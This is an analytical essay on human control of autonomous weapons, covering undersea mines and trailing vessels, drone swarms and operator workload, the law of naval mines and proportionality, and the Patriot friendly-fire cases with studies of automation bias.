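Suppose this takes 30 minutes and the sensor loses the submarine in the meantime. At 6 knots, a slow speed for a submarine that is trying to stay quiet, it can travel 3 nautical miles in any direction. It may therefore be anywhere in a circle with an area of π × 3², or about 28 square nautical miles (97 square kilometres). The area grows with the square of both time and speed:

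| Approval takes | Submarine at 6 knots | Submarine at 12 knots |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3 square nautical miles | 13 square nautical miles |
| 30 minutes | 28 square nautical miles | 113 square nautical miles |
| 2 hours | 452 square nautical miles | 1,810 square nautical miles |

The delay may let a submarine get out of a mine's range. Marine Technology Reporter gives the Mark 54 torpedo a range of at least six miles. A submarine detected 3 nautical miles from the mine and heading directly away at 6 knots would be 6 nautical miles off when permission arrived half an hour later. The torpedo would then have to search the circle for it and could target anything else that had entered, so firing on old information may endanger other submarines more than firing at once.

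This is the best practical argument for letting an underwater weapon fire without human approval, but it applies only if contact is lost. Had DARPA's plan worked, a vessel like Sea Hunter would have followed the submarine throughout the half-hour, staying in touch with its supervisors by satellite. They would still have known where the submarine was when the order came. Automating the pursuit gives people time to decide about the attack. A navy that could afford enough trailing vessels would have a weaker excuse for letting its mines fire without that approval.

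The enemy may jam the satellite link or sink the trailing vessel, and a submarine about to fire missiles will fire them in less than half an hour. A commander can prepare for this by setting limits of use, as for a loitering munition, that allow the weapon to attack only a particular class of submarine, in a named area, until a stated time. The commander still has to predict which other submarines might be in that area.

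### Friendly, neutral and nuclear-armed submarines

Navies reduce the danger to their own boats by giving each one a separate stretch of water. A commander can order friendly submarines to keep out of a minefield, provided they receive the message. Coordinating with allies is harder because few countries like to reveal where their submarines are. A neutral state has no reason to tell a foreign navy where its submarines are.

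A commander might add the sounds of friendly submarines to each mine's library so that the mine could recognise them, but an enemy who recovered a mine could then learn what those submarines sound like. The safest library for an unguarded mine would therefore contain only enemy signatures, which leaves the mine with no positive way to recognise friendly submarines.

A hypothetical example shows why a fairly accurate mine may not be accurate enough. Suppose ten submarines cross a barrier in six months, two of them hostile and eight friendly or neutral. The mines correctly identify 95% of hostile submarines and misidentify 5% of the others as hostile. On average, they will fire at 1.9 hostile submarines and 0.4 others, so roughly one torpedo in six will target a friendly or neutral submarine. The chance of at least one such attack is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. If the commander activates the barrier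 for only two weeks, and one friendly or neutral submarine passes in that time, the chance falls to 5%.

Any such mistake could kill an entire crew and bring a neutral country into the war. The example also assumes a war is under way. In peacetime, all ten submarines may be off limits, even those the mine identifies correctly.

Some of those submarines may carry nuclear missiles. Several countries rely on such submarines because an enemy who destroyed every airfield and missile silo on land would still face retaliation from the sea. UK Ministry of Defence officials say Atlantic Net will help protect Britain's missile submarines. If a country learned in a crisis that uncrewed vessels were following its missile submarines, its leaders might fear losing them all at once and feel pressure to launch their missiles while they still could. Even an unarmed vessel could create this pressure, because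 it could report a submarine's position to armed forces able to attack it.

DARPA aimed its programme at diesel-electric submarines. Few of these carry nuclear weapons, but in 2023 North Korea launched one that it says can fire nuclear missiles. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships pursued the Soviet diesel-electric submarine B-59 and dropped small signalling charges to make it surface. The Americans did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo, and members of its crew later gave conflicting accounts of how close the captain came to using it. With a perfect acoustic library, the Americans would have identified B-59's class but still not have known about the torpedo.

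However, American and Soviet submarines trailed each other for decades without starting a war. That record is reassuring, but crewed submarines are scarce and usually try to follow unnoticed. ACTUV was meant to follow openly, and cheap vessels could follow many submarines at once. A captain who knows that an uncrewed vessel is following him also has to guess what it carries. For the Australian navy, this uncertainty is part of the appeal. Rear Admiral Peter Quinn said in 2022 that adversaries would have to assume any Ghost Shark could have lethal effects, and that the vehicle would "generate doubt and uncertainty", according to The Drive's *This Is Australia's New 'Ghost Shark' Unmanned Combat Submarine*. Such doubt may deter an attack in calm times, but in a crisis it could also persuade a captain to shoot first, particularly at a vessel with nobody aboard.

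Even the decision to follow a submarine sometimes needs the backing of a person with political authority. Software can continue the trail, but someone should first decide whether to follow that particular submarine at that time.

### What the 1907 convention requires

Hague Convention VIII came out of a time when drifting mines were sinking fishing boats and merchant ships long after a naval battle. Its first article makes three demands:

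- An unanchored contact mine must become harmless within an hour, at most, after the person who laid it loses control of it.
- An anchored contact mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose from its mooring.
- A torpedo must become harmless when it has missed its mark.

The rules for anchored mines are weaker than they first appear, since such a mine may stay live for months with nobody nearby as long as its cable holds. The convention asks states to take "every possible precaution" to protect peaceful shipping and to do their utmost to make the mines harmless after a limited time. Once states stop watching the mines, it asks them to announce the danger zones as soon as military needs permit. It also forbids them to lay contact mines off enemy coasts and ports solely to intercept merchant ships.

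Read literally, the mine rules do not cover CAPTOR or Hammerhead, because both react to sound and the rules apply only to contact mines. The torpedo rule would apply in war to the weapons they release and to the Mark 48, the type Excalibur fired. That rule was written for torpedoes that ran straight and either hit or did not. A modern torpedo that passes its target may turn round and search again, so it is arguable when it has "missed". The sensible reading is that it must become harmless when its run ends.

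The convention does not cover a Ghost Shark that loses contact with its operators, because the vessel is neither a mine nor a torpedo. It does cover the mines a Ghost Shark lays if contact sets them off. But the convention applies only if every country fighting the war has joined it, and Russia never did. Lawyers often treat its basic principles as binding on every country anyway, though details such as the one-hour limit are then more open to dispute.

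The bigger limitation is that the convention has no rule about whether a weapon picks the right target. It deals with weapons that have escaped or missed. If a CAPTOR had mistaken a neutral submarine for a hostile one and sunk it with a torpedo that worked perfectly, nobody would have broken any of the three rules above. That attack would fall under other parts of the law, including the duty to take precautions. Still, the convention contains a useful idea for modern weapons, that the danger should end soon after control does. Under that principle, a remotely controlled mine would switch itself off if it received no signal from its operators for a set time. The navy would then lose part of its barrier whenever communications failed for that long.

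### Is the sea the easiest place to permit autonomy?

A weapon that attacks only submerged submarines in deep water is less likely to kill civilians than one that searches a road for trucks, because a submarine is military by nature and remains so. This advantage is smaller for weapons that can also attack surface ships, such as the Mark 48 torpedo, because merchant ships, ferries and fishing boats also use the surface. A navy that armed an uncrewed vessel with such a torpedo would need to restrict the weapon to submerged targets to keep the advantage.

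The claim is also right about the military need. Physics limits communication under water, whereas a drone crew on land can sometimes avoid jamming by using a fibre-optic cable. A navy that wants a barrier to work while out of contact must delegate some decisions to it.

Commanders still face hard judgements under water, even though few civilians are there. On land, a commander mostly needs to know whether the target is military and who is near it. Under water, those questions are usually easy to answer, but the commander has to know whose submarine it is, whether the two countries are at war, and what will happen if it sinks. A sensor can help identify the submarine, but the other two answers depend on governments and can change overnight, while a mine already on the seabed keeps its old settings.

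After a battle at sea, the law requires both sides to take all possible measures to search for the shipwrecked, a duty that comparisons with land also tend to miss. A mine cannot search, but an uncrewed vessel may be able to help. The Straits Times' *Carrier strike group deploys with uncrewed ship in US Navy first* reports that American forces used one to rescue two helicopter pilots in the Middle East. But people have to know that a vessel has sunk before they can send help, and they may not find out if a barrier fires without a communications link.

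The case for autonomy at sea is therefore stronger when a war is already being fought there. In wartime, a commander could reasonably activate a CAPTOR-type barrier for two weeks in deep water, after ordering friendly submarines away and warning neutral states. In a crisis short of war, a person should approve each torpedo, even if the delay lets most submarines escape.

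## Drone swarms under one operator

Forty drones over a front line might find something that looks like a target every few seconds. A single operator commanding them all can either check each one only briefly or let the drones choose some of the targets. A navy can ask a person to approve each torpedo from an undersea barrier partly because submarines seldom pass.

Armed forces are interested in having one operator control a swarm because drones now need so many people. Even a small drone can need up to six people to fly and maintain it, according to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*.

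### What makes a group of drones a swarm

The operator of a drone swarm gives the group an aim and limits of use, and software divides the search, the targets and the order of attack among the drones. The drones adjust to one another in flight, so if one drops out, another can take over its task. Light shows also fly hundreds of drones together, but a programmer fixes every path in advance, so a drone that fails leaves a gap in the picture.

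Some weapons coordinate in limited ways without much communication. The crew of a British aircraft can fire Brimstone missiles in a salvo, with the first attacking the highest-priority target, the second the next, and so on. Russian V2U drones have wings of different colours, which the Straits Times says mark each drone's place in a similar order of attack. If the second drone detects that the first has missed, it attacks the first drone's target.

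RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* (2026) argues that most current technology is better called "single operator, multi-platform", and reserves "swarm" for groups that react collectively to new situations. The distinction is useful because manufacturers use "swarm" for both. But how much a person has judged depends on which decisions the software makes.

### Three drones and two targets

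Suppose an operator studies live pictures of a radar and an ammunition truck, then orders three drones to destroy both. Drone A can reach the radar in 40 seconds and the truck in 60. Drone B needs 50 seconds to reach the radar and 100 to reach the truck, and drone C needs 90 for the radar and 80 for the truck.

Drone A is the closest to both targets but can strike only one. If the software minimises total flying time, it sends A to the truck and B to the radar, for a total of 110 seconds. Sending A to the radar and C to the truck would total 120 seconds. C therefore waits in reserve, and if the enemy shoots A down, the software sends C to the truck.

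The operator has chosen both targets, but nobody has chosen which drone attacks which target, which strike comes first, or which drone stays back. Most of these choices are harmless, and a commander who orders a platoon to take two positions leaves similar choices to the platoon. But the order of the strikes can matter, because if the truck is close to the radar, people may run from the first explosion towards the second.

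Drone C creates a more serious problem. After the strikes, someone must decide whether the truck is destroyed or needs another hit. If software decides this from a picture, C may dive at a disabled truck whose driver is wounded or trying to surrender.

Suppose the operator only marks a valley on the map and orders the drones to attack military vehicles there. They find the radar, the ammunition truck and a farmer's lorry. The software divides the work as before, but it first classifies which of the three objects are targets, and no person has looked at any of them. The way it divides the work can also influence what it attacks, because a rule that favours short flights will send drones to whatever is nearest, which may be the lorry.

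### Perdix and OFFSET

In October 2016, three American F/A-18 fighters released 103 small Perdix drones over China Lake in California. The group had no leader and adapted as drones joined or left, according to *Department of Defense Announces Successful Micro-Drone Demonstration*. William Roper, whose office ran the test, said that humans would always be in the loop in future battle networks. But the test, as the department describes it, was about flying in formation and making decisions as a group, and it involved no targets for a person to approve.

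Teams in DARPA's OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) programme used mixed swarms of ground and air vehicles to search buildings and find hidden objectives in six field exercises at US Army urban training sites. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) measured how hard the commanders of one swarm worked during the last exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, and concluded that one person can supervise a swarm of that size.

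The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town with the vehicles as symbols. To have a building searched, the commander could choose specific vehicles or let a central program pick suitable ones nearby. In an Oregon State University article, Adams compared this to a quarterback selecting a play. A synthetic voice announced failed tasks, but the commander gave orders through handheld controllers and menus.

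*Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020) describes an earlier OFFSET trial that worked in a similar way. The user marked regions on a tablet, and the vehicles divided the exploration among themselves. The paper argues that this spares the user from managing each vehicle, though its team had not yet tested how much mental effort it would save.

Adams and her colleagues measured the commander's effort with sensors that recorded heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and the noise in the room. Every five seconds an algorithm turned these readings into an estimate of workload, and a score of 60 or more counted as overload. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1%) reached that level. The paper's figure of 3.2% seems to come from dividing by the number of normal estimates instead of the total.

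IEEE Spectrum reported that commanders were overloaded only 3% of the time, but overload was more frequent in some periods. When important visitors came to watch, one commander launched as many vehicles as possible at once. In the first 35 minutes, 70 of 432 estimates, or 16%, showed overload. The longest continuous overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, during network failures the next day. Drones in an armed swarm might keep proposing targets throughout such a period.

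The results should also be treated with caution because only two commanders took part, and both had helped to build the system. Watching a swarm is mostly visual work, but the headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload from a model of a different task. On the visitors' day, the commander sent out 74 physical vehicles in the first 35 minutes, and the count passed 100, reaching 103, only after the team added 30 simulated ones. The simulated vehicles were easier to handle because they could not get in one another's way. For the largest launch, with 140 physical vehicles in place, two commanders shared the work.

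The "single human" had help from a colleague who chose the mission plan and the tasks, and from others who changed batteries and watched for safety. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), an account of another OFFSET swarm, lists five human roles, including a commander who set objectives without directly commanding the vehicles, an operator, and an engineer responsible for the swarm's health.

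OFFSET's biggest limitation as evidence about armed swarms is that its "hostiles" and "non-combatants" were printed tags. A vehicle's camera read the tag and software looked up its meaning in a table, so nobody had to work out whether a person was a fighter. OFFSET therefore measured the effort of directing and tracking vehicles, but not the effort of judging targets.

One commander faced a decision similar to approving a strike. Both real and simulated drones were available, and the software would assign either. The commander had to select only simulated ones, because launching a real drone by mistake could have endangered the safety crew. The commander could manage giving orders to a hundred vehicles most of the time, but described feeling "red lined" when having to select them one by one, knowing that a wrong choice could injure someone.

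### Swarms in Ukraine and the programmes of 2026

The best-documented use of swarm software in combat involves much smaller groups. *Drone Swarms Go to War*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, summarizes a Wall Street Journal report on Swarmer, whose software Ukrainian units use. A typical group has three drones, one for reconnaissance and two that carry up to 25 small bombs each. The operator sets the zone to search, orders strikes on targets marked in the reconnaissance drone's video, and can abort the mission. The drones determine when each bomber acts, based on its distance, battery and remaining bombs.

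A person approves the target, so the system is semi-autonomous if crews use it as described. Two details weaken that person's control. To avoid jamming, the operator can transmit to the swarm only once a minute, so an order to abort may be delayed by up to a minute, long enough for someone on foot to cover more than 80 metres. The bombers also keep attacking until software recognises that the target is destroyed, so one approval could in principle release 50 bombs, even though the operator might have wanted to stop after the first because the survivors were surrendering.

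One Ukrainian officer said that his unit had used the software more than 100 times. The Decoder's *Ukraine now uses AI-controlled drone swarms against Russian targets in military operations*, which draws on the same newspaper report, describes missions with three to eight drones and a crew of three, down from nine. The company, Swarmer, had tested groups of up to 25 drones and was preparing a test with 100. It has since claimed more than 100,000 combat missions, but that total does not separate swarms from single drones.

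It is unclear how common swarms are at the front. *Drone Swarms Go to War* calls them a "battlefield staple", whereas RUSI says that nobody has used them on any meaningful scale in Ukraine. RUSI seems closer to the evidence, since the usual group is three drones. Another Ukrainian system, Pasika, leaves more of the choice of targets to people. Its drones fly to an area and circle until the operator tells them which targets to strike. A Ukrainian operator told the Straits Times that it works well against massed assaults, which can move too fast for crews who send drones one at a time.

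The American military tested a swarm with live warheads in early 2026 as part of a Pentagon programme called Swarm Forge. CHIP's *Trzy cele zwalczone jednocześnie po raz pierwszy w historii* (2026), an article on a Polish technology site, reports that one soldier supervised three small drones as they attacked three separate targets. The soldier gave general orders, and software from Auterion coordinated the attack. If a drone loses contact with the operator, it continues its task. Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, praised the military's willingness to put live warheads on swarms that an operator does not directly control.

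The American company Shield AI tested a mixed group of drones in Oklahoma, with a V-BAT relaying messages to fast Hornet attack drones. According to RBC-Ukraine, the company's software reassigned targets between the drones in flight without human involvement. If people chose all the targets, the software controlled only which drone attacked each one, but if it could add targets that the drones detected, it also controlled what they attacked.

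*Pentagon Announces Development of Software to Control Drone Swarms* (2026), from the Russian state news outlet Sputnik, reported that in November 2026 the Pentagon announced software that will let one operator control a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles on land, at sea or in the air. Such software would make it easier to direct more vehicles, but it may not increase the number of targets a person can judge.

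### Five vehicles or a hundred

RUSI cites a 2007 study which predicted that one person could reliably control no more than five vehicles, even if they were perfectly autonomous, and says that 100 are possible today. Whether this is a twentyfold improvement in what an operator can do depends on what "control" means.

Researchers call the number of robots that one person can supervise without performance falling below the required level "fan-out". Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, stress that it has no fixed limit, because it varies with the task, the interface and the swarm's behaviour. A common formula for estimating it is:

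fan-out = 1 + neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time)

Neglect time is how long a vehicle can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator spends on it when it needs attention, and waiting time is the delay that comes with each interaction. Suppose a drone can work alone for 120 seconds, then needs 20 seconds of attention and causes 20 seconds of waiting. While it works alone, the operator can deal with three others at 40 seconds each. The operator can therefore handle four drones in total, which is a fan-out of 1 + 120/40 = 4.

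If one operator controlled 100 drones individually, at 40 seconds each, every drone would have to work alone for 99 × 40 seconds, or 66 minutes. It is much easier to give one order to a group of 25 drones. The same operator can then run four groups, and so 100 drones, without any drone working alone for longer than before. OFFSET's commanders did something similar when they ordered a group to search a building.

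RUSI's examples of progress are mostly about flying, such as 50 drones under one ground station in 2015 and the Perdix launch a year later. They show that critics underestimated how many vehicles one person could direct, but not that anyone can judge targets for 100 drones. An operator can move 25 drones with one order, but if the drones find 25 different objects, the operator has to assess each object separately.

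Even watching a swarm becomes harder when its size changes abruptly. Hunt and colleagues showed 34 people seven-second clips of up to 24 simulated drones in four colours and asked them to name the colour of the one that vanished. Adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy, but accuracy fell when the group grew by eight or more. People still reported a higher workload after small reductions than when the number stayed the same.

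An operator who takes over a colleague's drones during a battle might therefore be least reliable in the first few moments. This inference is tentative because the participants were watching moving symbols on a screen, and the paper notes that software could automate most such monitoring.

### Fifteen seconds for each target

The number of drones matters less for human judgement than how often the operator must make a decision. If each of 40 drones sends a target for approval every ten minutes, the operator receives four requests a minute and has 15 seconds for each. If a proper check takes 60 seconds, including time to see who is nearby, the operator can make only ten checks in ten minutes, enough for ten drones.

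Even ten is optimistic, because it requires proposals to arrive at regular intervals and the operator never to pause. If proposals arrive at random, a queue forms. The average wait before the operator began to look at a proposal would be about two minutes with eight drones and 30 seconds with five. An operator who falls behind has a strong reason to hurry, and may start accepting the software's proposals without a proper check (automation bias).

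A commander with 40 drones has several ways to deal with this, and each has a cost:

| Answer | What a person judges | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each strike | Every target, shortly before the attack | Most of the drones wait, and each needs a working link |
| Approve a target group | A column or formation | Its members may scatter, or other vehicles may join them |
| Approve an area and time | The place and its likely contents | Nobody looks at the individual objects |
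| Add operators | Every target, with the work shared | The swarm saves fewer people |
| Cap the number of strikes | How much force the mission may use | Lawful targets may escape |

Having the operator approve each strike protects bystanders best, if the link to the drones works. It also suits a system like Pasika, whose drones can circle while the operator decides. The commander gives up much of the speed that makes a swarm attractive, but can still use the waiting drones to search or to replace losses.

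An operator can approve attacks on ten tanks in a minute if they are driving in a column on an empty road, because one check can cover them all. That approval should lapse when the column breaks up. Otherwise the drones may start looking for tanks anywhere, as in Just Security's example of a scattered formation.

Approving an area and a time removes the queue. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish drone that chose and struck a target within an area that people had drawn on a map. A mistake in the map can lead to at most one wrong strike by a single drone, but a swarm of 40 could make 40 wrong strikes before anyone noticed. The commander should therefore know the area better before sending a swarm than before sending one drone.

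Four operators could in theory check the proposals from 40 drones, but they would have no spare time. Eight would be safer for keeping the average wait at about half a minute. Operators who share a swarm also have to coordinate. When two OFFSET commanders did so, the one whose workload the team recorded was never overloaded, but neither could see the other's orders until they were sent. By the end, both were sending vehicles to the same part of the town.

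A cap on strikes limits the damage if the software is wrong, but doesn't by itself give anyone time to judge. Forty drones would still generate 240 proposed targets an hour. If the cap allowed ten strikes, something would have to select which proposals the operator saw. If software ranked them, the operator would judge ten targets carefully but know little about why they had ranked highest.

These answers work better in combination. Over an area without civilians, a commander might approve a group of armoured vehicles as targets and cap the number of strikes. Where civilians may be nearby, someone has to check each target, so no more drones should propose targets than the operators can handle, though the others can still search.

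### Whether one order is one attack

The rule of proportionality applies to each attack, so it matters whether one order to a swarm counts as one attack or as many. Suppose a commander orders a swarm to destroy six radars in one air-defence network. Five are in open country, and the sixth is next to a clinic. Striking the sixth would probably kill four patients. It would also add little military advantage, because the network cannot work without the other five.

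If the order counts as one attack, the commander weighs four deaths against the loss of a whole air-defence network and may conclude that the harm is not excessive. If each strike counts as a separate attack, the commander weighs the same four deaths against one nearly useless radar, and the sixth strike is plainly unlawful.

The ICRC would accept the first way of counting attacks here, within defined limits, but that does not justify the sixth strike. However commanders count their attacks, the duty to take feasible precautions requires them to minimise civilian harm, and here they can leave out the clinic's radar while losing almost no military advantage. The way of counting matters more when every strike contributes to the result.

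Additional Protocol I also forbids bombardment that treats several clearly separate military objectives in a town as one. Its drafters had area bombing in mind, and a swarm that aims each drone at a particular vehicle is much more precise. Still, the rule suggests that an order to hit anything military in a town is not specific enough, because it lets the commander avoid considering each objective and the civilians around it.

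A swarm can also keep operating after the attack its operator intended is over. If five drones destroy five radars and a sixth, still armed, finds a command vehicle an hour later, the original order may not cover that vehicle. Roff and Moyes would then want a new human order. The ICRC's condition of defined limits leads to much the same result unless the commander had considered such vehicles beforehand.

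A commander can therefore reasonably treat one order as one attack when weighing the military advantage, but must still take precautions for every object the swarm might strike. In practice, the operator should be able to cancel one strike without ending the mission. An operator who can only abort the whole mission may let a doubtful strike go ahead to avoid losing five good ones.

### Testing for unexpected group behaviour

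A group of drones can act in ways nobody intended even if every drone follows its instructions. If a V2U loses sight of the drone ahead, it may move ahead of its turn, and the drones behind may follow it. They could then strike targets in the wrong order or fail to attack the most important one.

Each OFFSET vehicle planned its own path, but when dozens took off from a small area, they blocked one another. In *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*, Brown (2023) explains that the team studied congestion in simulation before the final exercise, adjusted the launch, and later compared the simulation with what happened in the field. So people can test for a group effect once they know what to look for.

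Vehicles still blocked one another on the visitors' day, and the commander's efforts to free them contributed to the overload. Group failures can thus take up the operator's attention just when the swarm most needs supervision.

The drones in a swarm may also share a weakness. During one OFFSET shift, in gusts of 28 miles an hour, drones of one older model began to fall from the sky soon after launch. The commander's display was not receiving the vehicles' positions at the time, so the commander could not begin recalling that model until the data returned. In an armed swarm, a shared fault in target recognition would be more dangerous than one in flying, because the drones would stay in the air and make the same mistake in several places.

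Testing every situation is impossible. Three drones have three links between them, and each link can be up or down, which gives eight combinations. Twenty-five drones have 300 links, and the number of combinations has 91 digits. Most of these would make no difference to the attack, but nobody can know in advance which ones would. A successful trial with three drones is therefore weak evidence of how 25 will behave.

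Repeated trials reduce uncertainty about a swarm's error rate, but slowly. If a swarm completes 100 test flights without a dangerous error, its true error rate could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, 1,000 missions would produce about 30 dangerous errors, assuming that the tests resemble combat.

Engineers can be more certain that a swarm will stay within its limits of use if they build those limits into each drone. If no drone can leave the area, attack after the deadline or strike without approval, the swarm can't either, however strangely it behaves. Engineers can test these limits one drone at a time.

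A cap on the group's total strikes is harder to guarantee, since drones that have lost contact cannot count one another's attacks. Before launch, the commander can enforce a cap of ten by giving ten of the 40 drones permission for one strike each. If the enemy shoots down one of those ten before it has used its strike, no other drone can make that strike instead.

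## What happens when people supervise automated weapons

The operator of a Harop can call off an attack, and the operator of a small swarm can approve each target. Both safeguards rest on the assumption that a person with the power to approve or stop an attack controls it. Air-defence crews have had this power over highly automated weapons since the 1980s, and investigations of some of their worst mistakes are detailed enough to test the assumption.

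The best-documented cases involve Patriot, an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work on the system as an engineering psychologist, much of it for the US Army. In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. A confused operator who does nothing therefore prevents an attack in semi-automatic mode but allows it in automatic mode.

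Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system designed to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly. When the Army fielded it in 1984, guidance told crews not to use the automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it against Iraqi Scuds, which arrive too fast for a person to manage each step of an engagement. The Army came out of the war confident in the system and kept using the automatic mode.

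### The Tornado

At 2:48 in the morning on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The crew sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, to which a friendly aircraft should reply automatically, and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

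The British inquiry, reported in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that the Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault that its crew did not know about. The Patriot battery could have tried a different IFF mode, but nobody had loaded the codes for it. Patriot's computer also used very broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles, covering types from all over the world and not just those Iraq was known to have, and the Tornado's descent fit them.

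The crew had little other information because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They reached their headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. FlightGlobal reports that they were monitoring up to 50 tracks at the time. It calls them "newly trained", which may be consistent with the Ministry of Defence's account that they were fully trained but had practised on generic threats, not on Iraqi ones or on false alarms.

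Patriot crews had learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and the rules allowed them to fire in self-defence. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators concluded this crew had acted within those rules, in "perceived self-defense". The British inquiry thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the crew had waited, but waiting could have killed them if the target had been a real missile.

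This crew had the authority to hold fire but no independent way to tell that they should. The computer had classified the Tornado as a missile partly because of the missing IFF reply, so the crew counted the same evidence twice when they relied on it too.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado incident, some units put their launchers on standby. Patriot could then stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status, which gave commanders a chance to check the target again. On 2 April 2003 this precaution failed, and a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

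Accounts of what happened differ. According to Hawley, electromagnetic interference between radars produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries under him were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no missile and homed in on the nearby F/A-18.

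According to US Central Command's summary, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and a command centre each mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile. Their reports seemed to confirm one another, so the operators grew "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered two missiles launched. The summary does not explain how anyone mistook an aircraft for a faster missile. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, gives an explanation closer to Hawley's. Patriot radars placed close together and following the same aircraft could generate "ghost tracks" of missiles.

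If Hawley is right, an officer set off an attack without deciding to make one, whereas if Central Command is right, people did decide, but on evidence that looked stronger than it was. Suppose each battery mistakes an aircraft for a missile one time in 100. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same aircraft one time in 10,000. If interference between their radars causes the error, both may be wrong together nearly one time in 100, and the second report then adds almost no evidence.

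The accounts also differ on blame. Hawley writes that an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight, a judgement he considers unfair hindsight. A Central Command spokeswoman told the Post that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### What the investigators concluded

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot a "substantial success" as a missile defence in Iraq. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. But the panel found that the identification friend or foe (IFF) system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and that batteries could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. It also found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks. The war had nine ballistic missile engagements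 amid some 41,000 coalition flights. The panel recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

Hawley led a study of how the Army had got into this position. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives "undisciplined automation" as the first cause. Designers automated whatever they could and left the rest to operators, without checking whether people could do it. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training did not cover this. The Army's own board of inquiry criticised that training for its "rote drills" and considered Patriot too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard.

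The other cause in Hawley's study is automation bias, the operators' excessive trust in the automation. In his view, this was not simply a personal failing, because the operators did what the Army had trained them to do. He concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, even if somebody is at the controls.

Hawley and *Machine Failing* disagree about whether such accidents are avoidable. Hawley calls them "normal accidents", meaning that complicated, fast-acting systems will inevitably produce some. *Machine Failing* puts more weight on the way the Pentagon buys software, which leaves soldiers little chance to comment until it is too late to change the design. Interference between radars may have been hard to foresee, but the IFF failures were well known. *Machine Failing* is more convincing about the Tornado. Tighter classification criteria, the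 missing codes or a cockpit warning of the fault might each have prevented that shootdown without requiring a more vigilant crew.

### Experiments on people who take advice from machines

Experiments can measure how often people defer to a machine, while accident investigations cannot because they cover only the cases where something went wrong. However, most of these experiments test people who have never operated a weapon.

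The largest study is Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), with 9,000 adults from nine countries. Participants classified aircraft as friendly or hostile, some with advice from a human analyst or an AI system, which the researchers described as either more or less competent. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the AI. Those who knew a little tended to trust it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty, self-confidence and the description of the adviser also affected people's answers.

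The participants were members of the general public, so the result does not show how a Patriot crew would behave. Knowing about AI in general is also different from knowing how a particular weapon fails. Patriot crews trained on their own system, but the training was too short for such a complex weapon and taught them to trust it.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated drone mission in which volunteers briefly saw images and decided whether each showed an enemy or a civilian. A robot programmed to respond at random then agreed or disagreed with them. When it disagreed, people changed their minds about two-thirds of the time, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than chance.

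These volunteers were not trained crews either, and they had no way of learning that the advice was random. Giving some weight to a second opinion is sensible after seeing a picture only briefly. Still, having the final say on every decision did not protect them from bad advice.

In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), Mary Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot, and Stephanie Guerlain had 42 members of the US Navy supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight and redirect them to urgent new targets while handling other tasks. With 16 missiles, the operators did significantly worse on three measures of performance and understood the situation less well. Performance declined once operators were busy more than about 70% of the time.

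This finding concerns workload, as do the estimates of how many drones one operator can manage. The Navy personnel had to choose which missile to send to a new target, but did not have to work out whether the target was really a school. An operator who had to do both would presumably reach the limit with fewer missiles.

### Why supervisors fail to catch mistakes

Time pressure makes an operator depend on the machine's existing assessment. The Patriot crew that fired at the Tornado had a minute to decide and no direct link to headquarters, so they had little chance to gather new evidence. More time does not always help. In 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes had about four minutes between detecting an Iranian airliner and firing at it, and spent part of that time misreading their instruments.

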